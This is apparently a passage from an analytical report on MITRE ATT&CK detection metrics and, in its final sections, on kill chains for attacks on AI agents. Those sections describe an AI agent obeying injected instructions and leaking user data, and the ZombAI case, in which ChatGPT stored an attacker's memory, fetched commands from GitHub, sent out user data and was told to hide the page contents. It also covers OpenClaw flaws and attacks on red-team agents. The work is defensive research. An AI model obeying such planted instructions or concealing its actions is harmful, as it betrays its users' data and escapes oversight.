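MITRE has since added tests with harmless activity. In its sixth round, whose results it published in December 2024, it tested 19 vendors against imitations of two kinds of ransomware and of North Korean malware for Apple computers. William Booth, who manages the Evaluations, told CyberScoop that there were large gaps between how much products detected and how well they distinguished malicious from harmless activity. High detection grades in the earlier rounds may therefore have been a poor measure of how usable a product was.

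The most recent results are from December 2025. According to MITRE (2025), this round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that often tricks people into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. For the first time, it included attacks on cloud services. One of the protection tests consisted entirely of harmless actions, so blocking any of them was a mistake. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that the products of Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one of these actions.

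Sophos says its product detected all 28 substeps of one attack, with "Zero misses." Forrester found that Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts in the detection tests, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a handful per attack. The products with few alerts combined related alerts into single cases, so they had not necessarily detected less. Some of the Sophos alerts were of low or medium priority, and users might never see them. Even so, a buyer could not judge from the detection percentage alone how much work the product creates.

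In another test, the intruder changed which outside systems a company trusts to confirm its users' identities. MITRE dropped that test because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration.

Only 11 vendors took part in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were absent. Forrester thinks some vendors prioritized their own product work over taking part. Shen and colleagues had named SentinelOne and Palo Alto among the strongest performers in the earlier rounds, so the 2025 results can't show whether the industry as a whole has improved since 2022.

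### How long intruders go unnoticed

Test results matter less than what happens in real break-ins. When MITRE promoted ATT&CK in its early years, it pointed to a real-world problem. MITRE's *Detecting the Adversary Post-Compromise with Threat Models and Behavioral Analytics* (2016), a set of slides, begins with the figure of 146 days, the median time that an intruder spent in a network before anyone noticed. The figure comes from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins and publishes statistics about its cases every year. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the latest median at 14 days. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* and later summaries by SecurityWeek and Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent, fill in most of the years between:

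| Year of the investigations | Median days before discovery |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Since MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015, the median has fallen by about 90%. But it had already halved between 2011 and 2014, before the catalog was public. The Cyber Kill Chain dates from 2011, so it could have contributed to the earlier fall, but the timing is no better evidence for the Kill Chain than for ATT&CK. Organizations were also buying new security software and hiring more staff in these years, and any of these changes could have produced the same decline.

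The kinds of attack also changed. Between 2019 and 2020, ransomware rose from 14% of Mandiant's cases to 25%, and the median time before an intrusion was detected fell from 56 days to 24. Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, so they want the victim to notice. The 2020 median was 5 days for ransomware cases and 45 for all others, so much of the fall came from ransomware attackers revealing themselves. Defenders probably made some real progress too, since 45 days was still below the 2019 median for all cases.

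The recent rise from 11 days to 14 has a similar explanation. Mandiant attributes it largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans hired as remote IT workers, both of which went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. A change in the mix of cases can thus move the median even if every defender does as well as before.

Some of the longest intrusions took place on network equipment, which usually can't run EDR software. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on such equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Without EDR, a company's detection rules have no records from this equipment to search, however carefully an analyst has labeled the rules. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

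A more direct measure of detection is how often victims find an intrusion themselves, before an outsider or the attacker tells them. In 2025 they did so in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes that organizations are getting better at seeing what happens on their networks. But the share was 47% in 2019 and 59% in 2020, so there is no clear trend. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions and those that victims handled without Mandiant.

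Earlier discovery helps only if it comes before the damage. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's red teams take five to seven days on average to reach their goal, which is less than the lowest median in the table. SecurityWeek notes that successful ransomware attacks increased rapidly while the time to discovery was falling, and that this time is not consistently linked to the harm done.

### Which measures reduce incidents?

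It would be more informative to know whether organizations that use ATT&CK suffer fewer or less costly break-ins. Researchers have studied similar questions about other security measures. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that relate security measures to incidents in real organizations.

The strongest predictor was how much of an organization's systems an attacker could reach. The insurance broker Marsh found that organizations that "harden" their systems, for instance by switching off functions they don't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. No other measure in its study had an effect larger than 2.92. Prompt patching came second across the studies. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times more likely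 to make a claim. An attack-stage taxonomy might help a company decide what to harden first, but the company can harden and patch its systems without one.

How an organization implements a security measure seems to matter more than whether it has adopted it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, reduced the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of individual Microsoft accounts. In Marsh's study of whole organizations, it had the smallest effect of the eleven measures tested. Woods and Seymour suggest that organizations may roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. A survey that asked companies whether they use ATT&CK would have the same problem, because a company that tests its rules against a red team every few months and one that has only bought a product that puts ATT&CK labels on its alerts could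 both say yes.

The review also shows why simply comparing adopters with non-adopters could mislead. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second proof of identity does not restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour think that organizations with this protection are probably better at security in general and so better able to recover. Companies that use ATT&CK may likewise have fewer serious incidents because they have more skilled staff.

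Size could distort the comparison in the other direction. Among web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, such as phishing sites. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. If large organizations are more likely to use ATT&CK, its users could report more incidents than other organizations even if ATT&CK helps them.

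Research on ATT&CK hasn't yet dealt with these problems. Roy, Panaousis and colleagues' literature review, *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework in Research and Practice* (2023), found a lack of studies on how well ATT&CK supports intrusion detection in practice. A later review, *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025), finds that researchers usually judge effectiveness by a system's accuracy, false alarms and speed, or through case studies. These methods can show that a particular detector works, but to show that ATT&CK makes organizations safer, researchers would have to follow similar companies that adopted it at different times and compare their incidents before and after adoption over several years. Insurers already have the claims data, but they would also need to know when each company adopted ATT&CK and what the company changed as a result.

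## Does covering more listed techniques mean better protection?

Technique coverage, the number of ATT&CK techniques a security product has rules for, is a poor measure of protection. Coverage is easy to count, whereas companies rarely know how many break-ins a product has prevented. But a technique counts as covered even if its only rule is weak, EDR software has no good way of detecting some techniques, and vendors give the same behavior different labels. A missing rule can still point to a gap worth closing, but a high count is weak evidence that a product would catch an intruder.

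Most of the evidence comes from Virkud and colleagues, who studied rules from three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and from Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. They compared the rules as of October 2022 with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques. Both the rules and ATT&CK have changed since, so the percentages below don't describe today's products.

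### How coverage is computed and who uses it

Coverage is the share of ATT&CK techniques that appear as labels on a product's rules. Carbon Black's 867 labeled rules covered 105 of the 191 techniques, or 55%. Many products show coverage as a colored ATT&CK chart. The software company TeskaLabs publishes one in which a cell is green if at least one rule maps to the technique, and darker green if more do.

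The coverage number is easy to produce because nobody has to run an attack, and people outside security can understand it. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, including some that promoted their results in MITRE's tests. Consultants audit their clients' coverage. The three commercial products together covered 138 techniques, or 72%, so a consultant could advise a client who owned one of them to buy another. The Western Australian Government's self-assessment guide, *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, says vendors should report their detection coverage monthly.

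Insurers may also begin to use coverage to set premiums, according to Virkud and colleagues. Insurers have to compare customers before a break-in happens, and most customers could supply a coverage figure. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

### Weak rules count as much as strong ones

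Vendors rate many of their own rules, so Virkud and colleagues could check how much of the coverage came from rules that the vendors themselves considered minor:

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with technique labels | 867 | 911 | 473 | 2,195 |
| Coverage, all rules | 55% | 52% | 48% | 79% |
| Coverage, medium risk or higher | No risk scores | 43% | 42% | 74% |
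| Coverage, high risk only | No risk scores | 25% | 26% | 62% |

The Sigma figures use Sigma's ratings of how urgently an analyst should respond, which are similar but not identical to risk scores. Carbon Black rates its rules only by severity, the damage an attack could do. Counting only its high-severity rules lowers its coverage to 46%. This is a much smaller drop than for the other two products, but severity doesn't measure how often a rule is wrong.

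One of Splunk's low-risk rules raises an alert whenever someone runs `curl` or `wget`, two common download tools. Splunk gave it a confidence score of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1. The rule still covers Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique in which an intruder brings tools into the network. Another Splunk rule, for PowerShell sessions that certain Windows programs start, has six technique labels, so it could turn six cells green by itself.

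The other rules may still be useful despite the drop to about 25%. The researchers borrowed the cutoff for "high" from a scale for rating software flaws, and a rule just below it may still catch an intruder. Systems such as HOLMES and RapSheet also use weak alerts by combining them. But a company that leaves low-risk alerts unread gets much less protection than its coverage suggests.

A rule may also detect only one way of carrying out a technique, like the `wevtutil` rule for log clearing. Windows can run programs automatically at set times, and intruders use these scheduled tasks to restart their own programs. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, notes that an intruder can create one with the tool `schtasks.exe`, through PowerShell, or by editing the registry directly. Suppose a company's only rule for this technique raises an alert when `schtasks.exe` runs with the option `/create`,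 and that twenty intruders each create a task:

| How the intruder creates the task | Intruders | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| `schtasks.exe` under its own name | 5 | Yes |
| A renamed copy of `schtasks.exe` | 3 | No |
| PowerShell, without `schtasks.exe` | 8 | No |
| Editing the registry | 4 | No |

The company misses 15 of the 20 intruders, but its cell for scheduled tasks is green. If it wrote more rules and caught all 20, its coverage would not change. A first rule for some other technique, even one as vague as the rule for `curl`, would raise its coverage by half a percentage point. A team whose manager judges it by coverage therefore has a reason to write the vague rule.

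### Rules that shrink while the cell stays green

Analysts often reduce false alarms by adding exclusions, which are conditions under which a rule does not raise an alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced exclusions through nine years of changes to the Sigma rules. They counted 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, and estimated that about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions do not affect coverage, because a rule keeps its label however much analysts narrow it.

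One of these rules watches for programs that load a library for handling shadow copies, the backup copies that Windows makes of files. Ransomware often tampers with these copies just before it encrypts a victim's data, but ordinary backup software handles them too. In October 2022, the maintainers excluded every program in the Program Files folders from the rule. They left a comment asking users to replace the exclusion with the specific programs they run, but it was still in the public rule in 2026.

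An exclusion can be worthwhile, since analysts stop reading alerts from a rule that is nearly always wrong. The harm it does depends on whether an intruder can exploit it. An intruder without special privileges could match 64% of the file paths and names in these exclusions by choosing the right filename. The maintainers didn't seem to revisit exclusions sooner where the loss would matter most. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only Sigma coverage of a technique, 63 were still in place.

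Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied a public collection of rules, and companies that use them may adjust them. Their study also offers no evidence that intruders have used these gaps. But *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) likewise found that rule writers keep trading detection against false alarms, and that rules don't steadily move toward a finished version. A coverage chart may therefore look the same as last year's although the rules behind it now detect less.

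### Why some cells stay empty

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, and often found more than one reason:

- **No effective detection method (21 techniques).** MITRE itself warns of this for 14 of them. In Execution Guardrails, for example, malicious code checks that it is on the intended victim's computer before it runs. Those checks can look like any program gathering information about the system.
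- **Systems outside the product's reach (13).** These techniques involve infrastructure such as cloud servers and remote code repositories, while the products mainly monitor individual computers.
- **Dependence on the customer's own software (9).** To detect the theft of an application's access token, a vendor has to know which applications the customer runs.
- **Vague advice on detection (9).** MITRE suggests looking for unusual network traffic, for instance, without explaining what would make it unusual.
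- **Activity on other people's systems (8).** An intruder who researches a company on social media leaves no trace on its computers.

Another four require the software to trace a chain of events, which ordinary detection rules can't do. To reach 100%, a vendor would have to add rules that mostly produce false alarms or could never work, which would raise its score but might make its product worse.

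Some of the 53 gaps probably reflect a vendor's priorities instead. Sigma covered 151 techniques and the three commercial products together covered 138, so at least 13 of the 53 had a Sigma rule. Those rules may be too noisy for a commercial product, but someone thought they were worth writing. The researchers also inferred the reasons for the gaps from MITRE's text rather than asking the vendors.

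An empty cell can still matter to a defender. If intruders use the technique and EDR software can't detect it, the company needs some other protection, such as monitoring its cloud accounts or publishing less about its staff.

### Different labels for the same behavior

Comparing two products by coverage makes sense only if their vendors use the labels the same way. To test this, Virkud and colleagues searched the rules for names of particular threats, such as malicious programs, hacking groups and software flaws. They found 37 threats that at least two of the commercial products named. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels fully agreed for only one. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

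There is probably less confusion than these numbers suggest. The three products used 14 techniques for FIN7, a hacking group, with no overlap. But a group like that does many different things, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones, in which case the labels could all be right.

Rules that detect the same behavior are a better test, and Virkud and colleagues found several pairs that disagree. One pair concerns `nslookup`, a standard tool for looking up the internet address that belongs to a domain name. Intruders can hide instructions in the answers to such lookups, or hide stolen data in the requests. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for the tool:

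| | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Options that trigger an alert | `-querytype=`, `-qt=`, `-q=`, `-type=` | The same four, and `-retry=` |
| Technique | Application Layer Protocol | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol |
| Tactic | Command and Control | Exfiltration |

Virkud and colleagues' slides give the example of `nslookup.exe -querytype=A usenix.org`, a command that looks up the address of a conference organizer's website and would set off both rules. An analyst might conclude from Elastic's label that an intruder is controlling the machine, and from Splunk's that an intruder is stealing data. The command alone is consistent with either conclusion.

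If a company had both products, this command would turn two cells green, although the second rule detects almost nothing that the first one misses. The 72% that the three products covered together may include other cases like this. A consultant who recommends a second product because of its coverage could therefore be selling the client a relabeled version of what it already has. The labels also affect how alerts are linked, because RapSheet relies on the order of the ATT&CK chart and would put the same command at a different stage depending on the vendor.

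Labels can be inconsistent within one product too. Carbon Black had two rules for programs started by `lsass.exe`, the Windows process that handles logins. Any event that triggered the narrower rule also triggered the broader one, but only the broader rule had a label for password theft. Sigma's label field accepts any text. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found a rule that detects failed attempts to open Windows' database of services but is labeled Application Window Discovery, a technique for finding out which windows a user has open.

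### How MITRE and others responded

MITRE has long discouraged people from using ATT&CK as a checklist. Its *Get Started* page advises against aiming for 100% coverage, because not every technique is relevant to every organization. It also advises against marking a technique as covered after finding one way to detect it, and warns that the catalog is incomplete. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that users get this last point wrong more often than any other.

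Despite these warnings, companies have strong commercial incentives to emphasize coverage. Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* makes the same criticism of checklists, but the firm had used a "coverage" metric in its own guide to MITRE's evaluations, describing it as an upper limit on what a product might detect. One of the vendors in the 2022 data welcomed the researchers' findings, and its marketing staff hoped to use them to counter the emphasis on coverage in reports that rank products.

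MITRE's staff were less worried about inconsistent labels, and one argued that the variety might even be good. Virkud and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to cause problems for experienced analysts who use labels to help explain an alert. An analyst who knows how intruders misuse `nslookup` would inspect the network traffic whichever label appeared. The researchers object to counting the labels as a measure of security. They did not test whether analysts using different products reach different conclusions, so harm to investigations remains a plausible risk.

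Similarly, staff at the risk-assessment company found ATT&CK useful for explaining incidents but not for predicting them. One of them thought covering every technique was less important than checking that products are correctly installed and configured, and combining rules with software that looks for unusual behavior.

### Measuring depth as well as breadth

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published methods for scoring detection rules since September 2023, according to its *Changelog*. The newest version, which Feffer presented in September 2026, replaces the single green cell with several measures.

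*Implementation coverage* is the share of the known ways to carry out a technique that a company's rules can detect. If MITRE lists eight ways and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8. *Robustness* measures how hard it is for an intruder to avoid the activity a rule looks for, and *precision* measures how well that activity separates attacks from normal work. In the invented example, the company's rule detects only one of three ways to create a scheduled task, and its robustness is also low because an intruder can defeat it by renaming a file.

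Making a detection rule more robust can make it less precise. Every intruder who creates a scheduled task has to change certain system records, but so does every legitimate program that creates one, so a rule that looks for those changes flags both. A rule that looks for a particular malicious filename raises few false alarms but is easy to evade.

MITRE's center used a language model to build the list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small test attacks. The list can include only methods that someone has documented, so a defense with a perfect score could still miss a new method. A simple fraction of methods covered also gives a rarely used method the same weight as one that intruders use every day.

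Even so, the new measures are more informative than a label count. The center tried them on 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs, and its *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection. Some commercial software also lets companies grade their coverage of a technique instead of marking it yes or no. ServiceNow's *MITRE-ATT&CK Scoring definition* grades coverage as "Poor" if a company has only basic rules for a technique.

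No one yet knows whether companies with better scores on these measures catch more intruders. Cunningham (2026) asks security teams to try the center's scoring on one or two techniques that are hard to tell apart from normal activity, track their false alarms, workload and missed attacks, and send MITRE the results.

### Can language models label more consistently?

People can agree on ATT&CK labels fairly well if they follow a common procedure. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), annotators followed a six-phase process to label sentences from written reports about attacks. Their agreement was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that some of the vendors' disagreement comes from the lack of a shared procedure. The figure isn't directly comparable with the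 vendors' 12.5%, though, because the annotators labeled the same sentences while the vendors had written different rules.

Language models did much worse on the same task. Ryan and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 1, and the best open-source model reached 0.22, which the researchers consider too low for practical use.

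*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) reports a much better result, an F1 of 0.71, on a different kind of text. Its three models labeled reports from sandboxes, which are isolated systems where analysts run suspicious programs and record what they do. A sandbox report lists specific events, which may be easier to label than a written account of an attack, but the two studies also used different data. The models also shared some errors. All three missed masquerading, in which malicious files or programs are made to look legitimate, in each of the 21 reports where it appeared. If vendors relied on such models, their labels might become more consistent but still share the same mistakes.

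The researchers also ran the Sigma rules on the sandbox reports. The rules correctly identified 37 of the 254 techniques in the reports and raised 160 incorrect matches, for an F1 of 0.16. Sigma had covered 79% of ATT&CK in 2022, more than any of the commercial products. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sigma, because its rules are written for specific patterns in computer logs and may not match the same events in a sandbox report. But it shows that a collection with rules for most of the catalog may detect little when the records don't fit those patterns.

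## What stages does an attack on an AI agent go through?

Most documented attacks on AI agents share three steps. The attacker gets text into the agent's input, the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, and the agent then does something harmful with permissions it already had. Some attackers also make their instructions outlast the conversation, send the agent new instructions, or use it to reach other agents and machines.

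In the first half of 2026, researchers published three kill chains for attacks on AI agents. MITRE's ATLAS also catalogs these attacks, grouping them by the attacker's goal. Together, the four schemes can describe most known attacks, but they use the same stage names for different events, so two analysts could easily record the same attack differently.

### The promptware kill chain

Promptware is malware that consists of a prompt instead of a program. Security researchers proposed a seven-stage kill chain for it in February 2026. They argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for these attacks, because it describes only how the attacker gets in.

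Initial access is the prompt injection. An attacker only has to write something the agent will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a comment in a code repository, whereas a conventional intruder has to run a program on the victim's computer or log in with a stolen password. In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker only had to send an email, and the user didn't have to click on anything.

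Privilege escalation comes next. On an ordinary computer, this means gaining rights the intruder didn't have, such as an administrator's. In the promptware chain, it means jailbreaking the model, which is getting it to ignore its safety training or its operator's instructions. The attacker might ask it to play a role, or tell it that new instructions replace the old ones. The agent's permissions stay the same. An email assistant, for example, could already send mail, but now it follows the attacker's instructions.

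Reconnaissance comes third, not first as in the Cyber Kill Chain, because the attacker can leave it to the agent. The attacker uses the injected prompt to have the model list the files, tools and databases it can use and work out the next step. This helps if the attacker has hidden the prompt on a public website and doesn't know which agent will read it. An attacker who targets a known product can skip this stage.

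Persistence means that the attacker's instructions survive the end of a conversation. The attacker leaves text behind instead of a program that starts at login. Text in an email or a shared document takes effect again only if the agent retrieves it for a later request, but the agent's long-term memory, where products like ChatGPT store facts about the user, affects every conversation.

Command and control needs no extra program if the agent can browse the web. The stored instructions can direct the agent to fetch a certain page and follow the instructions on it. The attacker then only has to edit the page to give the agent new commands. In this chain, persistence is a precondition for command and control.

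Lateral movement is the spread of an attack to other agents, users or applications. Conventional intruders exploit a flaw in the next machine or reuse a stolen password, while promptware spreads through anything the agent can write to. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious prompt into the messages they sent, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. The taxonomy also classifies an agent opening another application on the same device as lateral movement. In a 2025 attack, for example, a calendar invitation got Google Assistant to launch Zoom and start a call that streamed video of the user.

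In the last stage, actions on objective, the attacker carries out their goal. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A chatbot may only give a false answer, but other agents have leaked company data or transferred cryptocurrency. In the most serious cases, the agent runs the attacker's code, which can start a conventional intrusion.

Most of the stages don't form a kill chain in the strict sense, because an attacker can leave them out. The designers say that an attack can skip both reconnaissance and command and control, and that only command and control requires persistence. An attacker can go straight from a successful jailbreak to stealing data.

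### One attack, stage by stage

In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack called ZombAI, which turned ChatGPT into a remotely controlled spy. It went through five of the seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** ChatGPT read a web page that contained Rehberger's instructions.
2. **Privilege escalation:** The instructions overrode what ChatGPT was supposed to be doing and made it save a new memory.
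3. **Persistence:** ChatGPT loaded that memory into every new conversation.
4. **Command and control:** The memory told ChatGPT to keep a counter and raise it by one each time a conversation began. ChatGPT then had to open the page with that number in a list on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and carry out the instructions it found there. Rehberger could give a new order by posting a new page.
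5. **Actions on objective:** ChatGPT passed the user's data to the attacker.

The attack involved no reconnaissance or lateral movement. It installed no program on the user's computer, so EDR software there would have had little to record. The only lasting trace was a few sentences in ChatGPT's memory, including an instruction not to mention the contents of the GitHub page.

### What the survey of 36 cases can show

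The designers applied their chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 went through four or more stages, though their table lists 22, of which 13 had four stages and nine had five.

Adding up the entries in that table shows how unevenly the cases use the stages:

| Stage | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
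| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

Every case has at least two stages, gaining access and achieving something, because an attack is written about only if it does both. Nearly all cases have a third stage, in which the attacker overrides the model's instructions. In all 13 four-stage cases, the additional stage was either persistence or lateral movement.

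The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as persistence. In nine of the 17 cases, the malicious text stayed in a message, document or similar record until the agent retrieved it. An analyst used to the Cyber Kill Chain might call that delivery rather than persistence. If persistence were not counted in those nine cases, only 17 of the 36 would have four or more stages.

The designers also conclude that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. The conclusion is plausible, since agents gained memory and more tools over those years. But the 2023 figure is based on only three cases, and the way the designers chose cases could have produced the same trend. They call the cases "prominent" without giving a rule for including them, and a new attack in 2025 probably had to do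 more than one in 2023 to become prominent.

The cases also come from a small group of people. Rehberger alone is the source of 12 of the 36. Three more come from studies co-written by one of the chain's designers. All three have five stages, and one is the only example of reconnaissance. Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers and security companies. These demonstrations are good evidence that such attacks work on real products, but they don't show how often criminals use them.

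The designers don't report having two people code the cases independently, and some of the codes are hard to reconcile. In two cases, Claude Computer Use, which lets Anthropic's model operate a computer, visited a malicious web page and then ran the attacker's code. One case has three stages and the other has four because the designers recorded lateral movement only in the second. The attacks may have differed in ways that the table doesn't show.

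Another coding rule lowers some of the counts by excluding command and control that works through ordinary malware instead of prompts. The designers therefore did not count it in the three-stage Claude case or in an attack on the coding agent Devin, although in both the attacker's code connected to an outside server that could then control the machine. An analyst using ATT&CK would almost certainly have counted it.

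### A kill chain for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) studied 470 security advisories, or reports of flaws, filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They propose six attack stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact.

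All of these except context manipulation are ATT&CK tactics. In context manipulation, the attacker corrupts the text the model works from, causing the model to request the harmful action. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that this needs its own stage because ordinary security checks happen too late to detect it. The software that approves or blocks the agent's commands receives a request that looks legitimate and can't detect that an attacker prompted it.

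They say that context manipulation has no equivalent in ATT&CK. MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, but still none of the 15 tactics is about manipulating a model's context. However, ATLAS has listed AI Agent Context Poisoning since September 2025, so the idea was already in a security catalog.

The advisories are weak evidence of how often attackers use context manipulation, because advisories usually report flaws that a developer can fix in one product. Prompt injection is a general weakness of language models and may go unreported. Only 11 of the 470 advisories mainly concern the agent's context window, the text the model can see. Flaws elsewhere can lead to the same result, but many are familiar software errors. For example, several of OpenClaw's messaging connections checked a sender's display name against a list of trusted people, although anyone could change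 their display name to match.

One attack on OpenClaw also fits poorly into the attack chain made for that agent. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, packages of instructions that it loads at the start of a session. An attacker published a skill that supposedly provided financial data but first required an extra utility. The agent passed the installation instructions to the user, and following them would have given the attacker control of the user's computer. Suwansathit and colleagues define execution as the agent issuing commands under the attacker's influence, but in this attack the user runs the utility.

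### A kill chain for agents that test security

Companies increasingly test their own defenses by having AI agents attack them. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such open-source agents to find out what happens if the target system's owner wants to attack the agent in return.

Their attack uses a decoy server with files that look valuable. In one version, the agent finds encrypted passwords, a program called `pwcrypt` that can decrypt them, and a log that seems to reveal the master password by accident. The agent downloads the program, checks it for malicious code and correctly finds none. But `pwcrypt` has a programming error. When the agent uses it to open a specially prepared password file, the error makes the computer run a command hidden in that file.

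Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt ten of the agents in a common test system and ran each with six leading models against three such decoys. The attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs. In the other four, the model refused to start the security test.

The kill chain describes what the attacker can do from there:

1. Run code in the worker, the isolated environment where the agent executes its commands.
2. Gain higher privileges, usually by moving from the worker to the orchestrator, the software that directs the agent.
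3. Make this access survive when the operator resets the worker.
4. Break out of the isolated environment.
5. Take over the operator's computer.

An attacker can skip stages if the agent is badly built. Three of the 12 agents had no isolated environment, so an attacker who could run code in the worker already controlled the operator's computer. In total, the researchers could compromise the operator's computer through ten of the agents.

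This attack contains no instructions to the model, so it doesn't meet the promptware chain's definition of initial access as prompt injection. An analyst could broaden the definition to include any misleading text or file, but it would then also cover ordinary deception.

### Where the three chains disagree

Even where the chains share a stage name, they often mean different things by it:

| | Promptware | OpenClaw | Security-testing agents |
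|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | The model ignores its rules (stage 2 of 7) | The attacker can run more than before, often by changing the agent's permission rules (stage 5 of 6) | The attacker moves from the worker to the orchestrator (stage 2 of 5) |
| Persistence | A separate stage | No separate stage: poisoned chat history is context manipulation, and a lasting backdoor is impact | A separate stage |
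| Lateral movement | A separate stage | No separate stage | Part of privilege escalation |
| Running the attacker's code on a computer | The last stage | Impact | The first stage |

The differences in the last row arise because the two chains cover different parts of an attack. The promptware chain stops roughly where a conventional intrusion begins. Pasquini and colleagues start there, and describe their whole chain as part of the exploitation stage in the traditional kill chain. An analyst could in principle join the two chains end to end, but the result would contain privilege escalation twice, once for persuading a model and once for moving between containers.

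The disagreements about order also come mostly from different definitions. If privilege escalation means jailbreaking, it has to come early, because the model must comply before anything else can happen. Suwansathit and colleagues put it after credential access because their attacker uses stolen credentials to gain more rights. In one of their examples, a flaw let the attacker choose which server OpenClaw connected to, and the agent sent that server its access token. The researchers also describe the group of flaws that includes this one using three stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, including command and control, which their own chain lacks.

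Some actions fit two stages even within a single scheme. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that lateral movement and privilege escalation are "closely intertwined" in the systems they studied. One of these systems, PentestGPT, lets its worker edit a settings file that the orchestrator reads at the start of every session. An attacker who adds a command to that file gains control of the orchestrator, and regains it each time a session starts. The researchers use this as an example of privilege escalation, but it would be an equally good example of persistence.

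### What ATLAS contains

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July 2026 data file and, like ATT&CK, doesn't put them in a fixed order. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model or creating data to fool it.

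Descriptions of ATLAS go out of date quickly. It now has tactics for both command and control and lateral movement. In the file, Command and Control is dated April 2024 and Lateral Movement is dated October 27, 2025. The total of 15 tactics in MITRE's release notes from earlier that October is consistent with the Lateral Movement date. Criticism that ATLAS had no lateral movement tactic was correct until that tactic was added.

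MITRE has added techniques for agents in several batches:

| Date in the file | Examples |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI Agent Context Poisoning; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| November 2025 | AI Agent Clickbait; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| January 2026 | Deploy AI Agent; AI Agent (using the victim's own agent for command and control) |
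| March 2026 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning; Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent |
| July 2026 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools |

The September batch consisted of 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity. Many of the later techniques describe attacks that researchers had demonstrated long before. Rehberger demonstrated ZombAI in October 2024, but ATLAS had no entry for poisoning an agent's memory until September 2025, and none for using an agent as a command channel until January 2026. An analyst who recorded the attack in 2024 would have had to use broader labels.

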